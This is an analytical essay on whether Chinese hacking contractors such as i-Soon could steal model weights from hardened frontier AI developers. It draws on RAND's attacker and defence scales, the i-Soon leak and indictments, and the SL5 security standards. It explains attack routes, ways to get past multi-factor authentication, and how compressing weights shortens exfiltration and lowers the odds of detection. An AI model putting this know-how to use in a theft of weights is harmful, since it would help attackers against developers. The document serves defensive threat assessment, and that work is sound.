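# Can Chinese Hacking Contractors Threaten Hardened Frontier AI Developers?

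## Who are China's hacking contractors, and what would they be trying to steal?

A hacking contractor is a private firm paid to break into computer networks, or to supply the tools, access or stolen data that others need for break-ins. In China, the main buyers are parts of three state organisations: the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service; the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police; and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). US authorities have accused several of these firms of spying for the Chinese state, which Beijing denies.

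The best-documented contractor, a Shanghai company called i-Soon, worked largely against soft targets, meaning organisations with weak or poorly monitored defences. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may be much harder to breach. Their most valuable files hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that takes the threat seriously builds and monitors its defences to resist skilled, persistent attackers. The question is whether Chinese contractors could steal the weights from a developer hardened in this way, or do an essential part of the job, or whether they mostly allow the state to hit more soft targets.

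Sources differ on whether to emphasize the scale or the skill of China's hacking. On 8 October 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI announced the seizure of seven internet domains that they allege served hackers working for Integrity Technology Group (Integrity Tech), a Beijing security company. Brett Leatherman of the FBI's Cyber Division said that China relies on contractors to "expand the reach and scale" of its hacking, according to *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations article *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* puts more weight on skill, calling China a "peer competitor in cyberspace" after its intrusions into telecom networks and US infrastructure. But it attributes much of that success to ageing, poorly defended American networks,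 so it is weak evidence about well-defended ones.

Headcounts do not settle the matter either. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites testimony in which the then FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Yet China Brief's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* treats the security agencies' heavy use of contractors as a sign that their own manpower is limited. *The Download*, a commentary from the Washington think tank R Street, warns against treating China as a "monolithic actor" and points to the infighting and low morale in i-Soon's files. Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up what China can do with all its resources and what one hired company can do. The rest comes from thin evidence, which consists of one large leak from one firm, plus indictments, affidavits and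 sanctions notices that no court has tested against the companies' own account.

### The customers and what they buy

On 16 February 2024, somebody leaked more than 570 of i-Soon's internal files on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The research group Natto Thoughts counted 120 agreements in them involving the firm's Chengdu office. According to China Brief, police departments and bureaus signed 66 of these, state security departments and bureaus signed 22, and the PLA signed one, which was the only contract classified "secret". The other 31 were with government agencies, institutes, state-owned enterprises and universities. Drew Thompson, a former US defence official who studied the same material, found that all the customers were at provincial level or lower, with none at ministry level.

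A provincial customer can still have major foreign targets. The MSS does most of its foreign collection through provincial departments and city bureaus, which cover different parts of the world. According to China Brief, the Shanghai bureau covers the United States and its main Western allies, Zhejiang covers northern Europe, and Qingdao covers Japan and the Koreas. If that division still holds, an American AI company would be Shanghai's responsibility, but China Brief says the division probably shifts with the state's needs.

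Police customers often have more local interests. In a contract with the police of Bayingolin, a prefecture in Xinjiang, i-Soon offered data on Uyghurs who might return to the region, drawn from its access to postal services in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the Malaysian military, and telecom operators in Kazakhstan, Mongolia and Pakistan. Under the same contract, i-Soon was to train officers in network attack, plan a training scheme with local schools, and equip the police to run their own hacking operations, which would make them less dependent on the firm.

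Other customers ordered intrusions more directly. In *Same Same, but Different*, a study of the leak for the security firm Margin Research, Bernsen (2024) found contracts in which a PLA branch in Hubei and the police of Haikou asked i-Soon to regularly copy the contents of victims' mailboxes. i-Soon also offered remote-control malware, social media monitoring, intelligence analysis, anonymous communications networks and training in how to use these products.

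Contractors also sell relay networks, which are groups of hijacked devices that attackers route their traffic through to hide its origin. US officials associate these networks most closely with Integrity Tech. In September 2024 the FBI dismantled a network that it linked to the company, made up of more than 200,000 infected home routers, cameras and other devices. The US Treasury says that Integrity Tech served both state security and public security bureaus. The company said the allegations had no factual basis, according to The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*.

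i-Soon's list of mostly police clients may not be typical. In August 2026 the US government disrupted platforms belonging to a group that it calls QTFY, which sells hacking services to the Chinese government and others, according to Kovacs (2026), in *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks*. Prosecutors allege that a company named Nanjing Xinjiuwei employed the group, and that its customers included the MSS and the PLA, a claim that Blaze Media's *China’s hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column, summarises. If they are right, some contractors serve the intelligence and military side of the state much more than i-Soon did.

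Explanations of why the state hires contractors are partly guesswork. R Street suggests that contractors may fill gaps in the agencies' talent or free officers for other priorities. China Brief links the industry's growth to Xi Jinping's more aggressive policies, which raised the demand for intelligence, and to a reorganisation that began in 2015 and probably moved military hackers away from civilian targets.

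Contractors differ from front companies. Hainan Xiandun, a defunct firm that researchers tracked for years under the label APT40, looked like a private business, but the Hainan department of state security had set it up and helped to run it. i-Soon, by contrast, was a business that had to win customers to make a profit. The difference matters for judging capability because a successful theft by a front company shows what the MSS can do, but is little evidence of what private contractors can do.

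### Primes, subcontractors, investors and rivals

Some Chinese firms bid for government contracts directly, while others work under a prime contractor, a large company that wins the contract and passes on parts of it. Bernsen identifies Qi Anxin, a security company listed in Shanghai with thousands of employees, as i-Soon's prime contractor. Qi Anxin was also i-Soon's competitor and a possible investor. i-Soon had around a hundred employees, and its chief executive claimed revenue of 70 million yuan, about $9.7 million, in 2021. It had taken money from venture funds and from Qihoo 360, China's largest antivirus company.

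The smaller firms also cooperated and quarreled with one another. NoSugarTech, a Chengdu start-up that also had backing from Qihoo 360's investment arm, worked on contracts with i-Soon, recruited from the same pool of people, and charged i-Soon for each use of a flaw in the QQ messaging service. Chengdu 404, a contractor whose staff the United States had indicted in 2020, had a public dispute with i-Soon over intellectual property in 2023. Before that, according to China Brief, the two companies' executives had colluded to fix bids at the expense of their government clients.

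Much of this is similar in the West, where small offensive security firms also work under defence contractors. Bernsen thinks the main difference is that a small Chinese firm will offer a wider range of services. Small Western firms seldom have more than two or three lines of business, and few governments invite private firms to carry out intrusions. i-Soon sold malware, surveillance, threat intelligence and intrusions, though its own employees said the quality was uneven.

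Chinese hacking contractors can draw on skills from other firms, so a contractor's own staff is a poor guide to what it could bring to an AI theft operation. Qi Anxin is the parent of Pangu Team, a group known worldwide for breaking into mobile phones, and i-Soon's founders knew its people well enough to ask for help with a student hacking contest. That request doesn't show that Pangu would lend its best work to a subcontractor, and Bernsen cautions that the files hold the sales pitches and gossip of one company. They show that firms can share skills, but seldom show how much sharing took place.

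### What an intrusion needs

According to Bernsen, an offensive operation needs four things: initial access to the target's network, malware to place there, a channel for sending commands to the malware and receiving its responses, and someone trained to run the operation. She adds that this person probably also needs a manager to set the rules. A customer can buy each part from a different supplier, and some companies sell the whole set as "access as a service".

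Initial access often begins with a software flaw. A known flaw is public and usually has a fix, so an attacker who relies on one generally needs a target that has not installed the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, and the word also refers to the exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Bernsen writes that an attacker will probably need a chain of several exploits, usually including a zero-day, against a target that has installed every fix. Such a chain is hard to build, and the code that first demonstrates a flaw may do no more than crash the program. Recorded Future judges in *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025) that China probably holds one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws, though a contractor can use that reserve only if somebody shares it.

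Many intrusions start at an edge device, such as a firewall, router or VPN gateway (the machine through which staff connect from outside), which sits between an organisation's network and the internet. These devices must face the internet to work, so attackers can reach them without tricking anyone. Exploiting flaws in them is only one way in. RAND lists 38 methods that could help a thief reach model weights, including stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and physical entry.

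### What a thief gains from model weights

A frontier model's weights are the product of enormous computing power, large amounts of data and techniques that the developer has worked out over years. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but serving millions of people with a stolen model would still take a great many chips.

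The developer also has no control over a stolen copy. Customers ordinarily use a model on the developer's computers, where the company can watch for misuse, block accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can run the model "without restrictions or monitoring", in RAND's words, and can train it further until it stops refusing. The developer cannot take the copy back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

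Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, are also worth stealing. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, compares them with weights. Stolen weights give the thief a capability to use at once. Insights help the thief to build later models too, but only with enough chips, data and engineers to apply them. A valuable insight may be short enough to pass on in a conversation, but a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which somebody has to exfiltrate, or copy out of the victim's network, without setting off an alarm.

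### RAND's two scales

*Securing AI Model Weights* also introduced two five-level scales, one for attackers and one for defences. The attacker scale runs from operational capacity level 1 (OC1) to OC5. Each level describes a single operation that takes at most roughly the effort listed below.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional security knowledge | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
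| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; low-priority work by capable groups |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer means but real access |
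| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

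RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only a handful.

The defensive scale runs from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5, and each level corresponds to the attacker level of the same number. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs. An SL2 system can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and an SL3 system can likely also stop criminal syndicates and insiders. An SL4 system can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state institutions. SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

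The scales simplify a great deal, and RAND presents the levels as thresholds along a continuum. They are based on interviews with 32 experts, supported by written sources. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, the levels that matter most for a theft from a hardened developer, than about the weaker attackers. The scales are still the common standard in public discussion of weight theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the attacker definitions unchanged in 2026, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* takes SL5 as the target for a whole facility. Both are RAND publications, so they are better evidence that RAND still uses the scales than that AI companies do.

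The levels describe operations, so a company has no fixed place on the scale. i-Soon's entire staff and a year of its claimed revenue roughly match the people and money of one OC4 operation, but OC4 also assumes a range of skills and state help. The firm would have had to drop every other customer to mount one alone. But even a modest contractor that supplies malware or a relay network to an MSS operation contributes to whatever level that operation reaches.

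## What stands between an attacker and a hardened developer's weights?

To steal a model's weights over a network, an attacker has to gain a foothold inside the company, acquire wider privileges, reach the machines that store or run the model, and copy out a very large file. The attacker also has to finish before the defenders notice and stop the theft. Any company with a competent IT department has some protection at the first two stages. A hardened developer also assumes that somebody will eventually get past these protections, and puts much of its extra effort into protecting the weights.

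### From a foothold to the weights

An attacker can gain a foothold through a known flaw that the company has not patched, an employee who gives away a password, or a supplier whose software the company trusts. RAND's benchmark for each security level lists the minimum measures that a system at that level should have. These include regular patching from SL1, faster patching at SL2, and still faster patching at SL3. From SL2, staff who do sensitive work should also log in with something like a hardware security key, a small device that the user must physically have, so that a thief can't get in with only a password.

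Attackers may get in through computers the company doesn't own. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, which began on an employee's personal computer. A media program on that computer was missing a security fix released more than two years earlier. An AI company with perfectly patched servers could be breached the same way if its staff can reach sensitive systems from home. Partly for this reason, the SL4 benchmark limits staff devices to a few functions, which leaves less to attack.

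RAND counts a foothold on an ordinary laptop as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the next step is to take over accounts with more access. The usual defence is to give each account only the access its owner's job requires. At SL3, a second person must also approve the most sensitive actions, so one stolen account is not enough to carry them out. The benchmarks also call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so an attacker with a zero-day for one layer still has to get through the others.

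Insiders skip the first stage and perhaps the second. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought no developer could secure its weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND proposes avoiding this dispute by letting researchers run and study the model through a restricted interface that makes copying the weights difficult, since most work with a model does not require reading the whole file.

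At SL4 the developer isolates the machines that store the weights and uses confidential computing where it is available. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so an attacker who controls the rest of the computer should be unable to read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported using it, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

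These defences protect only the copies they cover. Weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, according to *Security* (2025), a conference talk by a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies on defences against states. Business partners may also hold copies. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even under that restrictive policy, a thief could target either company.

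Monitoring matters at every stage. An SL3 developer looks for unusual behaviour automatically and by hand, searches often for signs of a break-in, and sets up honeypots, decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch. At SL4 it also protects the monitoring logs in hardware, which makes it harder for an intruder to erase the traces. Monitoring probably has limited effect, though, since RAND writes that most campaigns by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

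### Which attackers can do what

RAND sorted its 38 methods of attack into nine categories and scored each method from 1 to 5 for every attacker level. A score of 1 means that a single operation using that method has at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding against an arbitrary target, and a score of 5 means the chance is more than 80 percent. The last three columns below, counted from RAND's scores, show how many methods in each category score 4 or 5, meaning a chance of at least 60 percent.

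| Category | Methods | Examples | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Known flaws, zero-days | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, using exposed passwords | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or backdoors in login and encryption systems | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 0 | 1 | 2 |
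| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reaching a disconnected network | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, break-ins | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, services or code | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job applicants | 2 | 2 | 5 |
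| **Total** | **38** | | **13** | **18** | **29** |

OC1 attackers do not reach this mark on any method. OC2 attackers reach it on two: exploiting known flaws and deceiving staff. OC3 covers insiders as well as outside groups, and RAND scored whichever was best at each method, so the OC3 column may look surprisingly strong. No single OC3 group is likely to be good at all 13 methods.

An OC4 operation differs from an OC3 one mainly in its supply of tools and state help. RAND gives both levels a good chance of finding and using an individual zero-day (4 for OC3, 5 for OC4). The gap is wider for access to large numbers of zero-days and for eavesdropping and wiretaps. In both categories, OC3 scores 2 and OC4 scores 4.

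Moving from OC4 to OC5 adds 11 methods to the count, six of which involve people or buildings. RAND estimates that a top-priority state operation has more than an 80 percent chance of placing its own candidate in a job at the target, compared with roughly even odds for a standard state operation and at most 20 percent for any weaker attacker. Nine methods score above 1 only for OC4 or OC5. RAND's text counts eight, perhaps because it leaves out military takeover, which even OC5 is unlikely to manage.

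For most methods, RAND assumed an average technology company with SL1 defences, so these scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against a hardened developer. Each score also covers a single step rather than a whole theft. A theft that takes five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, would succeed only about a third of the time. But an attacker can often try again or switch to another method. RAND also warns that heavy spending on one category of defence does not make up for a gap in another.

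Some of RAND's scores apply to a hardened target better than others. Where a method consists of beating a particular defence, RAND assumed that the target has that defence, so its scores for reaching an air-gapped network, one with no connection to outside networks, apply directly to a developer that has built one. A typical operation by a leading intelligence agency (OC4) scores 2, meaning that an air gap would probably defeat it. One of the few operations that such an agency's government treats as a top priority (OC5) scores 4, meaning that it would probably get through.

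RAND's scores are a rough summary of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks but differed widely on physical attacks, human intelligence and zero-days at scale, which account for much of the gap between a strong criminal group and a state. RAND also thinks the scores may be too low, because many state operations never become public.

### Copying out a terabyte

The size of the weights is one of the defender's few natural advantages. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, a speed that many home connections reach, transferring the file takes about 22 hours. If the developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day out of the data centre, it takes 100 days.

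A cap of this kind works even against an attacker whose methods the defender has never seen. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The cap has to be in hardware to offer that assurance, because an attacker who controls the servers might switch off a software limit. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits from SL4 upwards.

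The delay also gives defenders more chances to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which defenders have the same probability *p* of detecting the theft each day. If copying takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1 percent daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 100 days succeeds about 37 percent of the time. With a 5 percent daily chance, the same thief succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Real detection is less regular, but the formula shows why a cap and good monitoring protect the weights much better together than either does alone.

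A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. In a test on a small open model, Brown and colleagues compressed the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, with little loss of performance after some retraining. The one-terabyte example uses eight bits per parameter, so the same compression would shrink its file about sevenfold and cut the 100 days to about two weeks. At a 5 percent daily chance of detection, the thief's odds of finishing undetected would rise from under 1 percent to almost 50 percent. The sevenfold figure is not established for frontier models, since the main experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. But a developer that sets its cap by the full size of the file is probably overestimating how much time it has to detect a theft.

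Legitimate users also need data to leave, which limits how far a developer can lower the cap. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages of 500 words a day. At about six bytes a word, 10 gigabytes would cover one day's text for roughly 330,000 such users, and the most popular chatbots have far more users than that. Images, audio and video would use up the allowance much faster. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not do much harm to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and a heavy burden on customers.

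Better compression can help the defender too. Ordinary text compresses more easily than weights, so a developer that compresses its model's answers can serve the same users under a tighter cap on outbound data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a layered design, in which the most capable model sends only very short answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full reply. This might suit a company that wants to guard one exceptional model. Outbound data is even easier to cap for a model that never serves the public, because the model needs to send much less of it.

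A network cap doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a storage drive, or protect a second copy of the weights kept somewhere without a cap. It also doesn't protect algorithmic insights, some of which can leak through a glance at a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Nor does it prevent distillation, because the thief collects answers that the developer intends to send.

Brown and colleagues tested some defences for the weights themselves and preferred forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks that let a developer show that a stolen model is its own. They found the watermarks cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark may help identify a theft afterwards, but the thief still has the model.

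### How well protected are developers now?

Outsiders have little information for judging a developer's defences. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both published in 2023, call for stricter safeguards as models become more capable. RAND noted in 2024 that such policies often define security levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, but had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures.

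The commitments are also voluntary, and the companies' approaches are inconsistent, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). Under self-regulation, a developer can leave the strongest states or its own trusted staff out of the attackers it plans for, and revise that choice later. A published promise is therefore decent evidence of what a company intends to resist, but much weaker evidence that it would keep a skilled team out.

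Outside assessments rate developers' basic security more highly than their defences against states. In its 2026 study of algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that the measures at the lower security levels are close to industry best practice, and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. This is a cautious guess about the levels that matter least here. The SL2 benchmark, for example, is not designed to stop insiders.

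*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. Another report, which its authors say circulated inside the Trump White House, went further and called all of the new American AI data centres vulnerable to Chinese espionage, according to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. But almost any connected system is vulnerable to a capable state that puts in enough effort, and calling the data centres vulnerable doesn't establish whether the effort needed is closer to OC3 or to OC5.

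Independent inspection could narrow this uncertainty, but inspectors need an agreed standard to test against. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that developers and data centre operators still lack a consistent, proven basis for assessing security. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST issued a first public draft of its threat and gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The programme of a workshop NIST held that month (NIST, 2026) listed separate talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a draft standard for SL5, and a framework from CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards.

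Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to enforce security standards for AI developers. They studied seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care sites, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They rated self-regulation low on the security it would achieve, even with more government help. Their strictest option would need a new law and would subject high-risk developers to inspections and independent government penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. They credited only this option with defending against states, and also expected it to burden industry the most.

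It seems reasonable to assume that leading developers have much of SL1 and SL2 in place, and that none has reached SL5. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much of SL3 and SL4 any of them has implemented. This uncertainty matters because those two levels should stop an attacker whose capabilities fall between those of a strong criminal group and a standard state operation.

### What SL5 would demand

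In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The most detailed plan since then is the SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, although the task force says this does not imply endorsement. The draft covers only what a developer would have to plan years in advance, such as buildings and chips.

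Under this plan, the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no external connections. The machines that handle the weights directly sit in even more isolated areas of that network, called "weight enclaves". Each enclave must fit within one facility, run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and physically limit the data that can leave. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, but they could experiment more freely elsewhere on the network.

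The buildings would resemble the rooms where governments handle secret intelligence. The standard calls for shielding against stray electromagnetic signals, interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person, and a ban on wireless devices. Nobody could work alone in the protected zones, and even an employee with the second-highest clearance would need a constant escort.

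Money alone would not solve some of the remaining problems. The chips that run AI models have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so AI developers would have to ask for them early in the design.

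People and training data are harder to secure than chips. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It also acknowledges that nobody has a robust way to detect malicious training data, which an attacker could use to corrupt a model or the research that depends on it. Whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between sites is also unresolved. If it cannot, large transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several locations.

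In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, RAND is more optimistic about a narrower task, running finished models. RAND argues that a company or government could already build an SL5 facility for this purpose with proven technology. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer's main research site is much harder to protect because hundreds of people may change code there every day.

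RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so even the narrower version is some way from routine use. In May 2025 the task force hoped to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, and in its 2026 draft it aims for 2028 or 2029. It wants a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Each company would still have to decide whether the security is worth the slower research.

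## How capable was i-Soon?

i-Soon was good at tricking people out of their passwords and at sorting the mail it then stole. It was much weaker at the technical work that a hardened target would demand, yet it still got into government networks and mailboxes in many countries. What that record implies for an AI developer depends on how well the victims had defended themselves, and on how typical i-Soon is of Chinese contractors.

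### How far to trust the evidence

The leaked files include internal chats, sales brochures, product manuals and lists of targets. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, an early analysis, treated their authenticity as undecided. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering*, a longer study by the French security company HarfangLab, says people in the field soon stopped debating whether the files were real. i-Soon's staff did not deny their authenticity when the Associated Press asked, and server addresses in the files matched hacking campaigns that researchers had already recorded.

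The leaked files may give a misleading picture of i-Soon's skill even if they are genuine. HarfangLab found no sign of tampering but could not rule out that the leaker had removed or altered some documents. Sales material tends to make a firm look better than it is, but SentinelOne thought the leaker had picked files to embarrass the company, which would make it look worse. The chats are probably the best guide to skill, since colleagues complaining to one another were not trying to impress customers.

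US prosecutors added a second body of evidence in March 2025, when they unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* covers intrusions from about 2016 to 2023. The Justice Department (2025) noted in its announcement that the charges were only allegations and that the defendants were still at large. A Chinese embassy spokesperson suggested that the charges were a "smear", according to Fortune (2025). The indictment's account of two failed attacks may be its most useful evidence of i-Soon's skill, because sales material would leave out failures.

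### Stolen mailboxes and borrowed tools

HarfangLab concludes that i-Soon gained access mainly through phishing, which means tricking people into opening a malicious file or typing their password into a fake page. One i-Soon product generated phishing links for Outlook users and, once a victim fell for one, kept copying that person's new mail. Prosecutors describe similar products for Gmail and Twitter. They also quote internal rules that barred employees from sending phishing messages in batches and required them to chat with a target before sending any link. Phishing of this kind takes patience and some knowledge of the victim, but not much engineering.

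i-Soon advertised that its mail products could get around multi-factor authentication, a login that asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. The Justice Department accepts that the Outlook product could do so "in some cases". HarfangLab found no technical explanation in the files and guessed that one product connected through mail protocols that did not enforce the second check. If so, the trick would have failed wherever the victim's organisation had closed that route.

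The firm's "Automated Penetration Testing Platform", possibly its flagship product, looks even less original. It scanned a target's machines, tried exploits against them, guessed passwords and built phishing pages. HarfangLab judges with medium-to-high confidence that i-Soon had put its own interface on open-source tools. Terms in a product screenshot came from Metasploit, a widely used kit of ready-made exploits, and the scanning options exactly matched those of nmap, a free network scanner. According to HarfangLab, a router that i-Soon sold for anonymous "overseas operations" probably just sent its traffic through Tor, a free public anonymity network.

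i-Soon's catalogue partly reflects what its customers wanted. HarfangLab thinks that i-Soon's police and military buyers were expanding their hacking faster than they could find skilled people, so they needed easy-to-use products. A contractor in that market might sell simple tools and keep better ones for itself. But HarfangLab found that i-Soon's own operations also used the malware it sold to customers, which is some evidence that i-Soon didn't do this.

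i-Soon's most capable Windows malware was probably a variant of ShadowPad, a remote-control program that several Chinese hacking groups have used. It seems more likely that the firm was selling a program that already circulated widely than that it wrote ShadowPad itself, because HarfangLab found that i-Soon had trouble obtaining malware. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* supports this explanation, since it found signs of "digital quartermasters", suppliers that equip several Chinese hacking groups with the same tools. HarfangLab does raise the possibility that ShadowPad originated with i-Soon, and writing it would have taken real engineering skill.

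The Linux malware matters more here because the machines that train and run large AI models generally use Linux. i-Soon offered two Linux programs, but in a chat between its chief executive and a senior colleague, one of them said that a project in Wuxi required Linux malware and the company had none. The two discussed getting it from other people. One of the programs was internally named "TreadStone", a name that also appears in the 2020 US indictment of the rival contractor Chengdu 404. HarfangLab therefore thinks Chengdu 404 may have supplied that program.

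i-Soon's biggest gap was in exploits. According to prosecutors, it boasted to customers of a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", but HarfangLab found hardly any exploits in its catalogue and judged that it could not develop them itself. In a chat where i-Soon's chief executive discussed flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, the participants preferred to wait for someone else to turn them into reliable exploits. Bernsen found that i-Soon relied partly on vulnerabilities from NoSugarTech and other firms, so the arsenal, if it existed, probably came from them.

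Much of i-Soon's own product development focused on handling stolen data. One platform displayed a victim's email as an ordinary inbox would, mapped who wrote to whom, searched for words such as "password" and used machine learning to classify messages. HarfangLab infers that the firm and its customers had more stolen data than their analysts could read. Such a platform could help a spy find algorithmic insights in an AI company's email, but it would not help steal the model weights.

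i-Soon was also careless about hiding its work. Employees named victims and approved attacks over instant messaging. Prosecutors allege that between 2013 and 2019 domains used in the hacking were registered in the name of the chief executive, Wu Haibo. SentinelOne describes a chat in which an employee had broken into a university that was not on the target list, and a supervisor dismissed it as an accident. Habits like these may do little harm in a quick mailbox theft. They would be a serious liability in an operation that had to stay hidden for weeks while a terabyte trickled out.

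A US attorney said when announcing the charges that the defendants had used "sophisticated hacking techniques", whereas HarfangLab called i-Soon's operations "crude". HarfangLab's description fits the published record better. The attacks in the indictment consist largely of phishing, and prosecutors do not allege that any of them used a zero-day, although they may hold evidence that they have not published.

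### Staff, revenue and prices

HarfangLab estimates that i-Soon had roughly 70 employees. Bernsen counted about 130 names on leaked staff lists, though some of those people may not have worked there at the same time. Prosecutors say the company had more than 100 employees at certain times. Many of them did not hack. Only the Chengdu subsidiary housed the research and intrusion teams, while the other two, in Yunnan and Jiangsu, consisted mostly of salespeople and technical support staff.

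In March 2022 one of i-Soon's engineers wrote that only four or five people in his department could carry out an intrusion. The company had three intrusion teams and one research team for overseas hacking. If by "department" the engineer meant a single team, and the other two intrusion teams were about as strong, i-Soon had perhaps 12 to 15 capable intruders. If he meant the whole division, it had about five. He may have been exaggerating out of frustration, but either number is far below the headcount.

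i-Soon's chief executive claimed revenue of about $9.7 million for 2021, but this is hard to check. Prosecutors put that year's revenue at "tens of million dollars", which would be at least twice as much, and say that executives expected about $75 million by 2025. Neither source separates hacking income from sales of platforms and training.

i-Soon charged relatively little for individual jobs. One leaked document lists a fee of $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry, and SentinelOne notes that data from other ministries sold for less. The firm sold access to a Vietnamese traffic police website for under $15,000. The US indictment alleges that i-Soon charged the MSS and MPS about $10,000 to $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into, and more for analysing the contents. Even if all of its claimed 2021 revenue had come from mailboxes at those prices, the firm would have sold about 130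 to 970 of them.

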